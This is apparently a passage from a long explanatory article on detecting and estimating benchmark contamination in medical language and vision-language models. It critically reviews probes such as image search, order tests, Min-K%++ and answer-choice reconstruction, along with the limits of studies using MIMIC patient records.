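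Here p is the probability of the actual token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. An item's score is the average of its lowest *K*% of z-values. In the MedQA example, "Cancun" is hard to predict from the preceding words. A model that had memorized the question would assign even that word a fairly high probability, so its lowest z-values would be unusually high.

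### Searching for matching images

In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu tried these methods on medical image benchmarks. They audited a chest X-ray model, CheXagent-8b, and three general models, InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Their test sets were the English part of SLAKE (1,061 questions), PathVQA (6,719) and VQA-RAD (451). For the text-based probes, they added 4,999 questions from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a larger set of medical image questions.

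They started with a nearest-neighbor search, comparing every test image with 1.85 million figures from PMC-OA. They used two image encoders, B-16 and the larger SO400M, which convert each image into a list of numbers, and compared these lists by cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). To set a threshold for each encoder, they sampled 5,000 PMC-OA figures, measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbor in the archive, and took the 1st percentile of those distances. This was 0.0180 for B-16 and 0.0154 for SO400M.

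B-16 flagged 19.8% of the SLAKE images and SO400M flagged 4.2%, but these percentages represent only 19 and four images, which implies that the test set has about 96. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one flagged image would be normal.

Xu, Wu and Ryu then compared all 20 distinct flagged images with their matches by eye. In 19 cases, the two images were the same type of scan from the same angle but showed different patients. They say the remaining pair might be a true copy and recommend that a radiologist check it. Frontal chest X-rays look much more alike than most journal figures do, so a threshold set on the whole archive is probably too loose for them.

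The controls support this reading. Neither encoder flagged any of 2,000 paintings or 2,000 ordinary photographs, but this only shows that the method can distinguish medical scans from other pictures. VQA-RAD is a more demanding control because its images are also medical but come from a different archive. SO400M flagged 0.9% of the VQA-RAD test items, close to the intended rate, but B-16 flagged 4.9%.

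The researchers also checked whether the models assigned higher probability to the correct answers when questions were about flagged images. The average difference in log probability per token (natural log) ranged from −0.22 for CheXagent to +0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers call the effect negligible because it has no consistent direction. But a difference of 0.27 means that Qwen2.5-VL gave each answer token about 31% more probability on average, though chest X-ray questions may just be easier for it than others. On closed questions, such as those with yes/no answers, the differences were within 0.15 in either direction.

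An image search covers only the archive being searched, so it can miss other sources of contamination. A model could have trained directly on the public collections that supplied the scans in SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Xu, Wu and Ryu recommend VQA-RAD as the safer benchmark for general models, but that advice shouldn't extend to models fine-tuned on VQA-RAD's official training set, which contains nearly all of the test images.

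### The order test on medical images

For the order test, the researchers added MedGemma-4B and two baselines, the general models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have no documented training on medical image questions. The table shows the p-values from 10,000 shuffles, with dashes where the paper gives no figure.

| Model | SLAKE (English) | PathVQA | VQA-RAD | OmniMedVQA copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
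| InternVL3-8B | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.139 | ≤0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0005 | 0.990 | 0.585 | ≤0.0001 |
| CheXagent-8b | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.952 | ≤0.0001 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.443 | 0.0020 | 0.120 | 0.0008 |
| MedGemma-4B | – | – | – | 0.0028 |
| BLIP-2 (baseline) | 0.31 | 0.0016 | – | 1.000 |
| InstructBLIP (baseline) | 0.97 | 1.000 | 0.91 | – |

With 27 tests, some p-values will be low by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Qwen2.5-VL's p-value on SLAKE becomes 0.0135, which is still significant at the usual 0.05 level. LLaVA-OneVision's p-value on PathVQA becomes 0.054, just above that level. BLIP-2 also had a low p-value on PathVQA, so Xu, Wu and Ryu withdrew their earlier claim that LLaVA-OneVision had memorized it. They think the low p-values came from the way PathVQA groups questions from the same source slide.

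On OmniMedVQA, the test flagged all five audited models but not BLIP-2. After the correction, MedGemma's p-value rose to 0.076, but the results for the other four remained significant. Xu, Wu and Ryu consider this their strongest evidence of text contamination and advise treating the public copy as contaminated. The advice is sensible regardless of the test results, because the copy contains only a training split, which developers are free to use.

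The evidence that the five models trained on the benchmark is weaker than the table suggests. BLIP-2's p-value of 1.000 means that nearly every shuffle was at least as likely as the published order. If the order carried no information, a value that close to 1 would be as rare as one that close to 0. The order therefore seems to matter for BLIP-2 too, but the published order is less likely than the shuffles, not more.

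The researchers also sorted the questions by answer length. No model is likely to have trained on the file in that order, but the test again flagged the same five models and not BLIP-2. They conclude that answer length doesn't explain the original result, but the opposite conclusion seems more natural. If the published order happens to group answers of similar length, that grouping could produce exactly this pattern, and BLIP-2 would be the wrong baseline for ruling it out. When they used an effectively random order based on a hash, the signal disappeared. As they acknowledge, it would disappear whether memorization or grouping had caused it.

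The calculation is also open to question because, according to the paper, a fresh set of shuffles needs only one saved score per question and takes about a minute, without running the model again. In the original test, each shuffle changes the text before each question, so the model has to process everything again. Rearranging saved scores can reveal that easy and hard questions are unevenly spread through a file, but not that a model has learned which question comes next. The same doubt applies to Qwen2.5-VL's result on SLAKE, although there at least the order didn't affect any other model's result.

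The test flagged no model on VQA-RAD. This is only weak evidence against contamination, since VQA-RAD has 451 test questions and Oren and colleagues demonstrated their method on sets of 1,000 or more.

### Two detectors that failed their control

Xu, Wu and Ryu also computed Min-K%++ scores with *K* = 20. To allow for differences between models, they subtracted the other three models' median score on each item. They flagged a model if the difference exceeded 100 on more than 5% of items. On SLAKE, the difference exceeded 100 on about 24% of items for both CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision.

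Another detector compared the 25 highest-scoring items for each pair of models. If two rankings of SLAKE's 1,061 questions were unrelated, their top 25 would have about 0.6 items in common on average (25²/1,061). CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision shared all 25. In an earlier draft, the researchers took this as a sign that the two models had trained on the same data.

Then they added BLIP-2 to the group. The first detector now flagged about 20% of items for all three models, and BLIP-2's top 25 were identical to the other two lists. Since BLIP-2 very probably had no such training, both detectors must have picked up something other than memorization. The paper explains the problem with a simple model of the scores. Apart from a constant and random noise,

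difference = (this model's gain − median gain) × (easiness of the item) + memorization

The gain is how strongly a model's score rises on easy items. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 scored very low throughout SLAKE, which lowered the median and made every other model look suspicious on the easy items. Most of the flagged items had short, closed answers.

The definition of Min-K%++ shows how the differences could exceed 3,000. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of one in ten million and puts almost all the remaining probability on a single alternative, perhaps the same answer in a different format. The standard deviation is then tiny, and z is about −3,200. A few such scores in two models are enough to distort the comparison.

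In a simulation with no memorization, the first detector flagged about 31% of items for a clean model. The chance of flagging a clean model rose from 0 to 100% once the comparison group included two low-scoring models. These results show that a handful of dissimilar models is a poor basis for comparison, but they don't show that Min-K%++ is useless on a single model.

### Testing detectors on known training data

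A detector's accuracy is easiest to measure on models whose training data are known. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods on 25 such models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

LLM Dataset Inference combines many weak memorization scores and uses a statistical test to decide whether a suspect dataset shows more signs of memorization than a similar one that the model was certainly not trained on. The method is sensitive to distribution shift, meaning any systematic difference between the two datasets. It correctly detected that the open model OLMo 2 had trained on the training split of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but it also flagged the training splits of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, that OLMo 2 had not trained on. A likely reason is that the training and test questions in those benchmarks differ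 in style or difficulty.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to write artificial text for the comparison, so no unseen dataset is needed. Its main limitation is that it needs many documents. With 2,000 documents, the artificial text was so unconvincing that a simple classifier could pick out the real passage in 88% of pairs from one web dataset. With nearly the full dataset, this fell to 55%, close to chance, and the number of correct results across all the datasets rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. The MedQA and PubMedQA test sets each have fewer than 2,000 questions.

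CoDeC, the third method, relies on the fact that an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model to predict the next one. If the model already knows the dataset, the example helps less or even gets in the way:

contamination score = share of items whose likelihood falls when another item from the same dataset comes first

A CoDeC score above 80% counts as contaminated and one below 60% as clean. CoDeC can distinguish broad types of data, but it gave nearly identical scores to the training and test halves of the same source. Its scores also varied with model size. On the GSM8K training questions, which all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on, the score was 86% for the smallest model, 56% for the middle one and 17% for the largest.

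Zarzecki and colleagues also tested LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC on seven medical models, including two versions of MedGemma. They treated the training splits of MedQA and MedMCQA as seen and the test splits as unseen, which gave 28 decisions per method. Always answering "unseen" would give 14 correct decisions. LLM Dataset Inference made 18 correct decisions and CoDeC made 11, with uncertain answers counted as wrong. LLM Dataset Inference never flagged a test split as seen, but it detected MedMCQA's training split in only four models and MedQA's in none.

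The study used the methods' default settings, and careful tuning might improve the results. It also tested no models larger than 27 billion parameters. Larger models can memorize more, which may make detection easier, but CoDeC's results on OLMo 2 are a reason not to assume it does.

### Indirect arguments

Some benchmark makers assess memorization from patterns in the scores instead of running a probe. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMedEval*, tested 172 open models on 326,100 medical questions, nearly all in Chinese. They give four reasons to think memorization doesn't dominate their results.

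Bi and colleagues first compared models' accuracy on national licensing exams from 2017–2020 with their accuracy on exams from 2021–2024. Of 168 models, 157 did better on the later exams, and average accuracy rose from 39.6% to 46.9%, whereas memorization of widely copied old exams should have raised scores on the earlier ones. But the later exams may have been easier, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge, and they could also have been copied online more often. The ranking of models was almost the same in both periods (a correlation of 0.98), but it would also be stable if the models had memorized a similar share of each period's exams.

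The argument about access is the least convincing. Bi and colleagues write that most of the exam content came from official archives and was not widely available online, but elsewhere they describe their sources as publicly released practice materials and archives in the public domain. A web crawler could have collected at least some of these.

They also point out that models trained to reason step by step scored 20–40 percentage points higher than general models. Memorized questions should have helped both groups, so memorization alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Bi and colleagues call this argument "suggestive but not probative." Memorization could still have raised every score, and test questions can also enter through the extra training that reasoning models get on problems with worked answers, as happened with Olmo 3 and the ZebraLogic puzzles.

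Finally, models often did better on exams for chief physicians than on entry-level exams, although the advanced exams are probably rarer online. This is some evidence that the models weren't simply recalling popular questions, but nobody has measured how often either kind of exam appears in the training data. Bi and colleagues rightly conclude that they can't rule out contamination, so their accuracy figures could be inflated by an unknown amount even if the ranking is sound.

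### Choosing a probe and interpreting the result

The choice of probe depends mainly on the tester's access to the model. Each probe also needs a control that shows what the result would be without memorization.

| Probe | Access needed | Control needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a question (MELD) | The model's text output | Texts the model has certainly seen, and new texts in the same style | Paraphrased copies; answers remembered without the wording |
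| Order test | The probability of any text the tester supplies | A comparable model older than the benchmark, and a check for grouped items | Items seen in another order; small test sets |
| Min-K%++ | The full set of next-token probabilities | New items of the same kind, scored by the same model | Faint traces of single items |
| Image search | None, but a copy of the likely training images | Similar scans from another source, and review by eye | Images from other archives |
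| LLM Dataset Inference | Token probabilities | An unseen dataset from the same source | Small datasets; weak memorization |

With a closed commercial model, completion is often the only probe available. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive case almost exactly, that is good evidence that the case was in its training data, but moderate similarity is weak evidence. With an open model, testers can use several probes, and results supported by more than one deserve the most weight. An image match shows only that a similar picture was available to developers, so separate evidence is needed to show that the model learned from it.

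A negative result can lower the odds of contamination only slightly. In medical tests by Zarzecki and colleagues, LLM Dataset Inference missed 10 of the 14 datasets that they treated as seen and raised no false alarms on the other 14. If there were an even chance that a model had trained on a particular benchmark, and the method performed as it did in those tests, a negative result would lower that chance from 50% to about 42%. Nobody has measured the miss rate of most other probes on medical data, so the same estimate isn't possible for them.

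## Estimating how much contamination raised a score

A probe can show that a model has probably seen a test question, but not how many points this added to the model's score. This matters when developers dispute a ranking. In 2026, a paper in *Nature Medicine* reported that general models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed specialist tools such as OpenEvidence on medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence replied that contamination made the benchmarks unreliable, as Kucharski describes in *Benchmark bickering*. Even if the general models had seen every question, that alone wouldn't show that contamination caused their lead.

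The inflation in a benchmark score is the share of items the model saw in training times the extra accuracy it gained on them from having seen them, so both have to be estimated. Researchers mainly use two designs. One is to split the benchmark into items the model has probably seen and items it probably hasn't, then compare its accuracy on the two groups. The other is to change the items so that memory no longer helps, then measure how far accuracy falls.

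### What the two designs assume

Splitting a benchmark into seen and unseen items gives the right answer if the labels are correct and if a model with no exposure would find both groups equally hard. Wrong labels can hide most of the inflation. Suppose a model has seen 60% of a benchmark and scores 10 points higher on those items as a result, which adds 6 points to its overall score. A probe detects a third of the seen items and raises no false alarms, so it labels 20% of the benchmark "seen". Half of the remaining items were also seen, so contamination raises the score on the "unseen" group by 5 points. The measured gap between the groups is therefore 5 points. Multiplying it by 20% gives an estimated inflation of 1 point, a sixth of the true figure.

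More generally, if the probe flags a share *q* of all items and detects a share *s* of the seen ones, then

estimated inflation / true inflation = (*s* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

This holds only if the two groups are equally hard. If the flagged items are easier, the model will do better on them even if it has never seen any of them, and the estimate can be too high.

Contamination can be estimated without probes by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* used two date-based checks and found no sign of a substantial direct effect of contamination.

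Changing the items avoids having to label them, but it works only if the change removes the benefit of memory and leaves the question equally hard for a model that has never seen it. Otherwise,

drop in accuracy = (benefit of memory that the change removes) + (difficulty that the change adds)

An experiment that measures only the drop can't separate these two parts.

### Reconstructing a question from its answer choices

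In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal split benchmarks using a probe that needs only a model's text output. They tested 14 models from six providers on 3,076 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets. Each model answered the questions in the usual multiple-choice format, then without the choices. Finally, it saw only the choices and had to write the question they belonged to.

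The researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to grade the free-text answers and check whether each reconstructed question tested the same knowledge as the original. The last two tests excluded PubMedQA, whose answer choices are the same for every question, leaving 2,576 questions. The main analysis covers 12 of the 14 models. The other two, added to check the effect of model size, followed the same pattern.

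The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. In the multiple-choice format, all 12 models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 percentage points on average (88.4% compared with 81.0%). Without the answer choices, the gap was 14.5 points (62.9% compared with 48.4%).

Across the models, the reconstruction rate correlated with multiple-choice accuracy at 0.87. Contamination could explain this, but so could general ability, because a model with more medical knowledge is better both at answering questions and at guessing a question from its answer options.

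A quarter of the questions times a gap of 7.4 points gives about 1.9 points of inflation. This combines the reconstruction rate of the strongest models with the average gap of all 12, so it is better to calculate inflation separately for each model. The table shows the results for six models.

| Model | Share reconstructed | Accuracy on those questions | Accuracy on the rest | Gap in points | Share × gap |
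|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 11.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 12.9 | 1.2 |

For all 12 models, the result is between 0.9 and 1.8 points. With the choices withheld, the rough calculation gives 0.25 × 14.5, or about 3.6 points. Multiple-choice scores are so close to 100% that they leave less room for a gap, so the larger figure doesn't mean that memory matters twice as much when the choices are withheld. The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) are about 1.8 times as high for reconstructable questions in both formats.

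### Why 1.9 points is neither a ceiling nor a floor

True inflation could be higher because the probe misses some exposure. A model might recall an answer when it reads the case but fail to reconstruct the case from its four short answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal write that memorization can explain only the questions that a model both reconstructed and answered correctly, which were 6.9–25.2% of the total. That seems too strong, since a model may also have memorized answers to questions it couldn't reconstruct. They also point out that accuracy on the other questions stays close to each model's overall score, but those questions make up 73–91% of the total, so the two figures could hardly differ much.

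True inflation could also be lower, because easy questions are easier to reconstruct. The answer choices in the question about the man who had been to Cancun include chlamydia and the bacterium that causes syphilis, so a model could guess that the question is about a sexually transmitted infection without having seen the question before.

Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 inspected 120 reconstructions that the judge had accepted. Both classed 107 of them as something a model could infer from the answer choices and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail that could only have come from memory. The researchers note that this is a weak check, because their prompt had told the models not to invent patient details.

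The researchers also compared different models on the same question, which controls for its difficulty. A model that could reconstruct a given question was not significantly more likely to answer it correctly than a model that couldn't (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43). This suggests that the 7.4-point gap mostly reflects differences between questions, but it doesn't rule out contamination. If a question appears widely online, most of the models will have been trained on it, and comparing them doesn't reveal a benefit they share.

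Finally, the models completed the second half of 180 questions, once with the name of the benchmark in the prompt and once without. If they had memorized the benchmarks word for word, the name should have helped. On a scale of 0 to 100, average overlap with the real text was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it. With the name, only 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly verbatim, compared with 4 without it.

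The reconstructed questions therefore probably don't inflate scores much, perhaps by less than the 1–2 points in the table. We can conclude much less about questions that a model has seen but can't reconstruct. Running the probe on newly written questions would be a useful extra control. If the strongest models could also reconstruct a quarter of those, memorization wouldn't be needed to explain their rate on the public benchmarks.

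### Splitting by how repetitive the answers are

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a different signal in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, contains 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets. Medical experts wrote the reasoning steps for each question, so the benchmark can score a model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

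They looked for contamination with CDD, a method that assumes a model reciting memorized text will write nearly the same thing every time. For each question, they generated one output by always taking the most likely next token, then 50 more with some randomness. They counted how many of the 50 were within an edit distance of 5% of the first output's length, and flagged the question if the share was above 1%, so a single near-copy was enough.

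The method flagged 25.2% of the questions for MedGemma-27B and 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. For the other nine models tested, it flagged between 0% and 7.6%. The method could not be used on OpenAI's o3 because users can't control the randomness of its output.

Zhou and colleagues then rescored the models on 200 questions that showed no signs of contamination. Reasoning scores hardly changed, but the accuracy of final answers fell notably for a few models, including MedGemma-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. This selection depends on how the models behave, whereas the MedPsy rescoring removed questions that also appeared in training text.

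The drop in accuracy for the two models with the highest flag rates suggests memorization, because the other models should have lost accuracy too if the 200 questions were simply harder. But a model can also give nearly identical outputs because the question is easy for it or because it tends to write short, formulaic answers. Removing such questions would lower its score even if it had memorized nothing. Memorization is harder to detect in a model that writes long chains of reasoning, because two long outputs will rarely match closely even if the model has memorized the answer.

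The sample also limits the estimate's precision. MedGemma-27B answered 38.4% of the full set correctly, and at that accuracy a score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The stability of the reasoning scores is easier to accept because the experts wrote the reference reasoning for this benchmark, though a model's training data could still include a similar explanation from a study site.

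### Replacing the correct answer

Removing the correct answer from a question is the simplest way to make a remembered answer useless. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers." A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68 questions.

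| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The changed version of a question requires somewhat different reasoning from the original, although Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same and that a model that truly reasons should therefore do equally well on both. To answer the original, a model only has to decide which option is best, but to answer the changed version, it has to be confident that three options are all wrong, including any that is nearly right. This is harder even for a model that has never seen the question. Models may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is seldom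 correct.

A model that has memorized the original answer could even answer the changed version correctly, by choosing "none" because that answer is missing. The drop in score could therefore be larger or smaller than the inflation.

The numbers are also rough. DeepSeek-R1's drop is only six questions. The paper's text lists three of the drops under different models than its table does, though the table matches the scores. Its confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from a set of 74 questions instead of 68. The broad result probably holds despite these problems, because four of the models lost at least 18 questions each.

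### Adding irrelevant details and changing names

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedDistractQA, which adds a sentence to each MedQA question and leaves the answer choices unchanged. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, each using a medical term from one of the wrong answers in a way that had no bearing on the patient's case. Some use the term in a non-medical sense, for example by saying that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. Others attach a condition to a bystander, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

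Accuracy fell by 2.2–17.8 points with the first kind of sentence and by 1.3–17.9 with the second. Commercial models lost just under 4 points on average, while general open models lost almost 11. Models that scored higher on the original questions usually lost less.

This is a poor test for contamination because the whole original question is still there. A model that had memorized the question could still give the memorized answer despite the new sentence, so a small drop is as compatible with memorization as a large one. The drop also has a plausible explanation unrelated to memorization. Exam questions rarely include irrelevant details, so a model may treat every detail as a clue. In one question about a boy with bloody urine, GPT-4o treated a joke about single-stranded DNA as a hint and chose a virus with that kind of genome, even though its response included the fact that the virus doesn't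 usually cause urinary infections.

Vishwanath and colleagues also added passages from a standard textbook, Harrison's *Principles of Internal Medicine*, to the original questions. The effect ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. If relevant textbook passages can lower a model's score by 10 points, a drop of that size after adding a sentence is weak evidence of memorization.

In 2024, researchers made a smaller change by swapping the brand and generic names of drugs in medical exam questions. This changes the memorized wording but keeps the clinical problem the same. But a model may have seen one name much more often than the other in training, so its score can drop because it knows the new name less well. It may also still recognize the question from the text that wasn't changed.

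More recent tests use adaptive changes. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, from July 2026, describes a system in which an attacking model searches for changes that make the tested model fail, using narrative distractions, misleading cues and physiologically impossible values. The researchers tried it on MedQA and on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria from physicians. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't measure inflation, because a longer search will find more failures whether or not the model has seen the questions.

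### Removing or swapping the images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) stress-tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on medical questions with images. In the 2025 preprint, removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Many of the *JAMA* questions can probably be answered from the text alone. Topol (2026) announced in June that the stress test had appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

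The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Without it, GPT-5 still chose the right answer 37.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer. GPT-5 may have memorized some of the answers, since many of these questions are online. But it may also have inferred the answer from the options, for example if the question writers chose wrong options that resemble the right one.

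Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. The question text alone was not enough for GPT-5 to recall the right answer, which isn't surprising because the text is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" The original options must have helped, but the result doesn't show whether they helped GPT-5 recall a question from its training data or only made the answer easier to guess.

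With the image present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. This change in difficulty shifted the score by far more than most estimates of contamination's effect. Shuffling the options had smaller effects, lowering GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points without the image and raising it by 4.6 points with it. Those are differences of ten and eight questions, so chance could explain much of them.

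In the last of these tests, a model that relies on memory should answer incorrectly. For 40 questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model could lose points by repeating the original answer from memory, but also by misreading the new image, and the researchers acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. Comparing how often each model chose the original answer with how often it chose another wrong option would be more informative.

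### Turning a drop into an estimate

In *From Small to Large*, the largest study of a changed format, withholding the answer choices cut average accuracy by 31.3 points, to 50.9%. This drop is very weak evidence of contamination, because ordinary elimination could account for most of it. A model that knew the answers to 50.9% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest would score about 63% with the choices shown. If it could rule out two wrong options on each question it didn't know, it would score about 75%.

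Some questions also depend on their answer options. One MedMCQA question asks for the true statement about a lower baby molar, and without the options, many answers would be correct. Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation, because a licensed veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts on free-text answers agreed with 49 and rated the other borderline.

Withholding the answer choices also doesn't stop memory from helping, because a model that has memorized a question with its answer can still write the answer. Its score could therefore fall less on memorized questions than on new ones.

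The two MedGemma models lost the most, 40.0 points for the 4B version and 37.6 for the 27B version. MedGemma 4B lost 42 points on MedQA, where the 12 models lost an average of 29, but on the newer MedBullets questions it lost 28, the same as the average. More exposure to MedQA or its format could explain the larger drop on MedQA. However, MedBullets is also public, and a pattern like this could easily appear by chance when comparing 12 models on three benchmarks.

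To estimate how much contamination raised a score, researchers would need to make the same change to new questions of the same style and compare the drops. Suppose replacing the correct option lowers a model's score by 25 points on MedQA and by 20 points on new questions. The added difficulty would account for about 20 of the 25 points, and memory might explain the other 5. This comparison assumes that the change makes old and new questions harder by the same amount, which is a much weaker assumption than that the change adds no difficulty. None of the drops described above was compared with a drop on new questions.

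### Comparing exam scores with clinical performance

People also cite the gap between exam scores and scores on clinical text. Wu, Gu and colleagues' *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks from 59 datasets of hospital notes, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The paper contrasts DeepSeek-R1's score of 92 on a set of USMLE questions with its overall score of 44.2 on BRIDGE. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score without examples in the prompt, 44.8. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) attributes the 92 and the 44.8 to the same model.

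The gap of nearly 48 points for DeepSeek-R1 is between scores on different tasks with different scoring rules. The BRIDGE score is an average over eight types of task. The best model scored 87.6 on deciding whether one clinical statement follows from another, but only 18.4 on writing answers to questions and 9.9 on assigning standard medical codes, so a different mix of tasks would give a different average. The average also doesn't measure the share of tasks a model handled, so it doesn't support the claim in Medical Economics that the best model handled fewer than half of them.

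Some of the gap comes from models not knowing what kind of output a task requires. Five examples in the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 44.2 to 51.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 43.8 to 55.5. Wu and colleagues checked their benchmark, BRIDGE, for contamination and found that most tasks did not appear to be in the models' training data. BRIDGE may therefore be fairly clean, but it is not a clean version of the USMLE.

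A rank correlation avoids the problem of different scales because it depends only on the order of the models. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and compared the results with the models' scores on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical subjects of MMLU. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and clinical performance was 0.59, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically. Scores on the different benchmarks correlated much more strongly with one another.

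A correlation of 0.59 means benchmark scores are useful for narrowing a list of models, but not reliable enough for choosing between two similar ones. It doesn't measure contamination. Uneven contamination could lower it, but so could differences in the skills that clinical tasks require or in how 168 separate studies graded the answers. The closer agreement between benchmarks isn't evidence that they are clean, because a model that has seen one public question set has often seen the others.

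## Why patient records that no model has seen are hard to find

Estimating inflation properly requires test material that the model has never seen. Hospitals write new patient records every day and keep most of them off the web, but they can share very few, and researchers use those few for training as well as testing. Developers have also trained models on much larger collections, which contain the records of whole populations.

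### A few shared datasets for both training and testing

Only 5% of studies that evaluated language models in healthcare used electronic health record (EHR) data, according to a *JAMA* article cited in *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The Stanford publication adds that most published results rely on either MIMIC or private data that other researchers can't check. Privacy rules prevent hospitals from posting records on Hugging Face, the platform that hosts many general benchmarks.

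MIMIC's users typically make their own splits, so one team's test patients can be another team's training patients. For example, in *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV that ended in a hospital admission. A model must list the diagnoses from the record as it stood at admission. They split the usable visits by patient, with 113,814 for training and 6,975 for testing, and fine-tuned a small model on the training visits. This keeps the study's own training and test patients separate, but a model that another team had trained on a random 90% of MIMIC-IV's patients would have seen about 6,300 of the test visits.

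*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses MIMIC's chest X-ray reports for both training and testing. The study examines whether language models can tell serious errors in a report from harmless rewording. Its test has 400 pairs of reports. For training, the researchers sampled 2,000 reports from the same collection of 227,000 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write two altered versions of each. If the test pairs use 400 different reports and nobody removed those reports before sampling, a random sample of 2,000 would include three or four of them on average.

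In the study by Lu and colleagues, Claude analyzed the test examples to write a description of each type of error, and these descriptions guided the training data. The researchers told Claude not to copy or paraphrase the examples, but a training set can be fitted to a test without containing any of its items. They also plan to release their data, which would add 4,000 AI-altered reports to the material derived from MIMIC.

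MIMIC is still useful for testing a model whose training records are known. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model trained on records with German diagnosis codes and then tested without further training on 8,150 patient sequences from MIMIC-IV. Its AUROC for kidney disease was 0.694. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who develops a condition than to one who doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. The same test would be harder to interpret for a commercial language model that might have trained on MIMIC.

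Stanford has released three alternatives to MIMIC, called EHRSHOT, INSPECT and MedAlign, which together cover 25,991 patients. They have a fixed split between training and test patients, and Stanford HAI says the university has followed it for all the record models it has released. This protects comparisons between those models, but another developer with access could still train on the test patients. Researchers are also already reusing the notes in other benchmarks, such as FactEHR, a fact-checking benchmark that draws on both MIMIC and MedAlign.

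### Access agreements and the EarlyDx probe

MIMIC's access agreement restricts what signatories may do with the data. It gives the data's owner a list of users and grounds for action against anyone who breaks the rules, but it can't show what a closed model was trained on. A developer might have collected MIMIC text from a derived dataset, a code repository or a research paper without signing the agreement. The *EarlyDx* paper, for example, prints a shortened example record of a 60-year-old man with bleeding around the brain, including his vital signs, lab values and part of a scan report.

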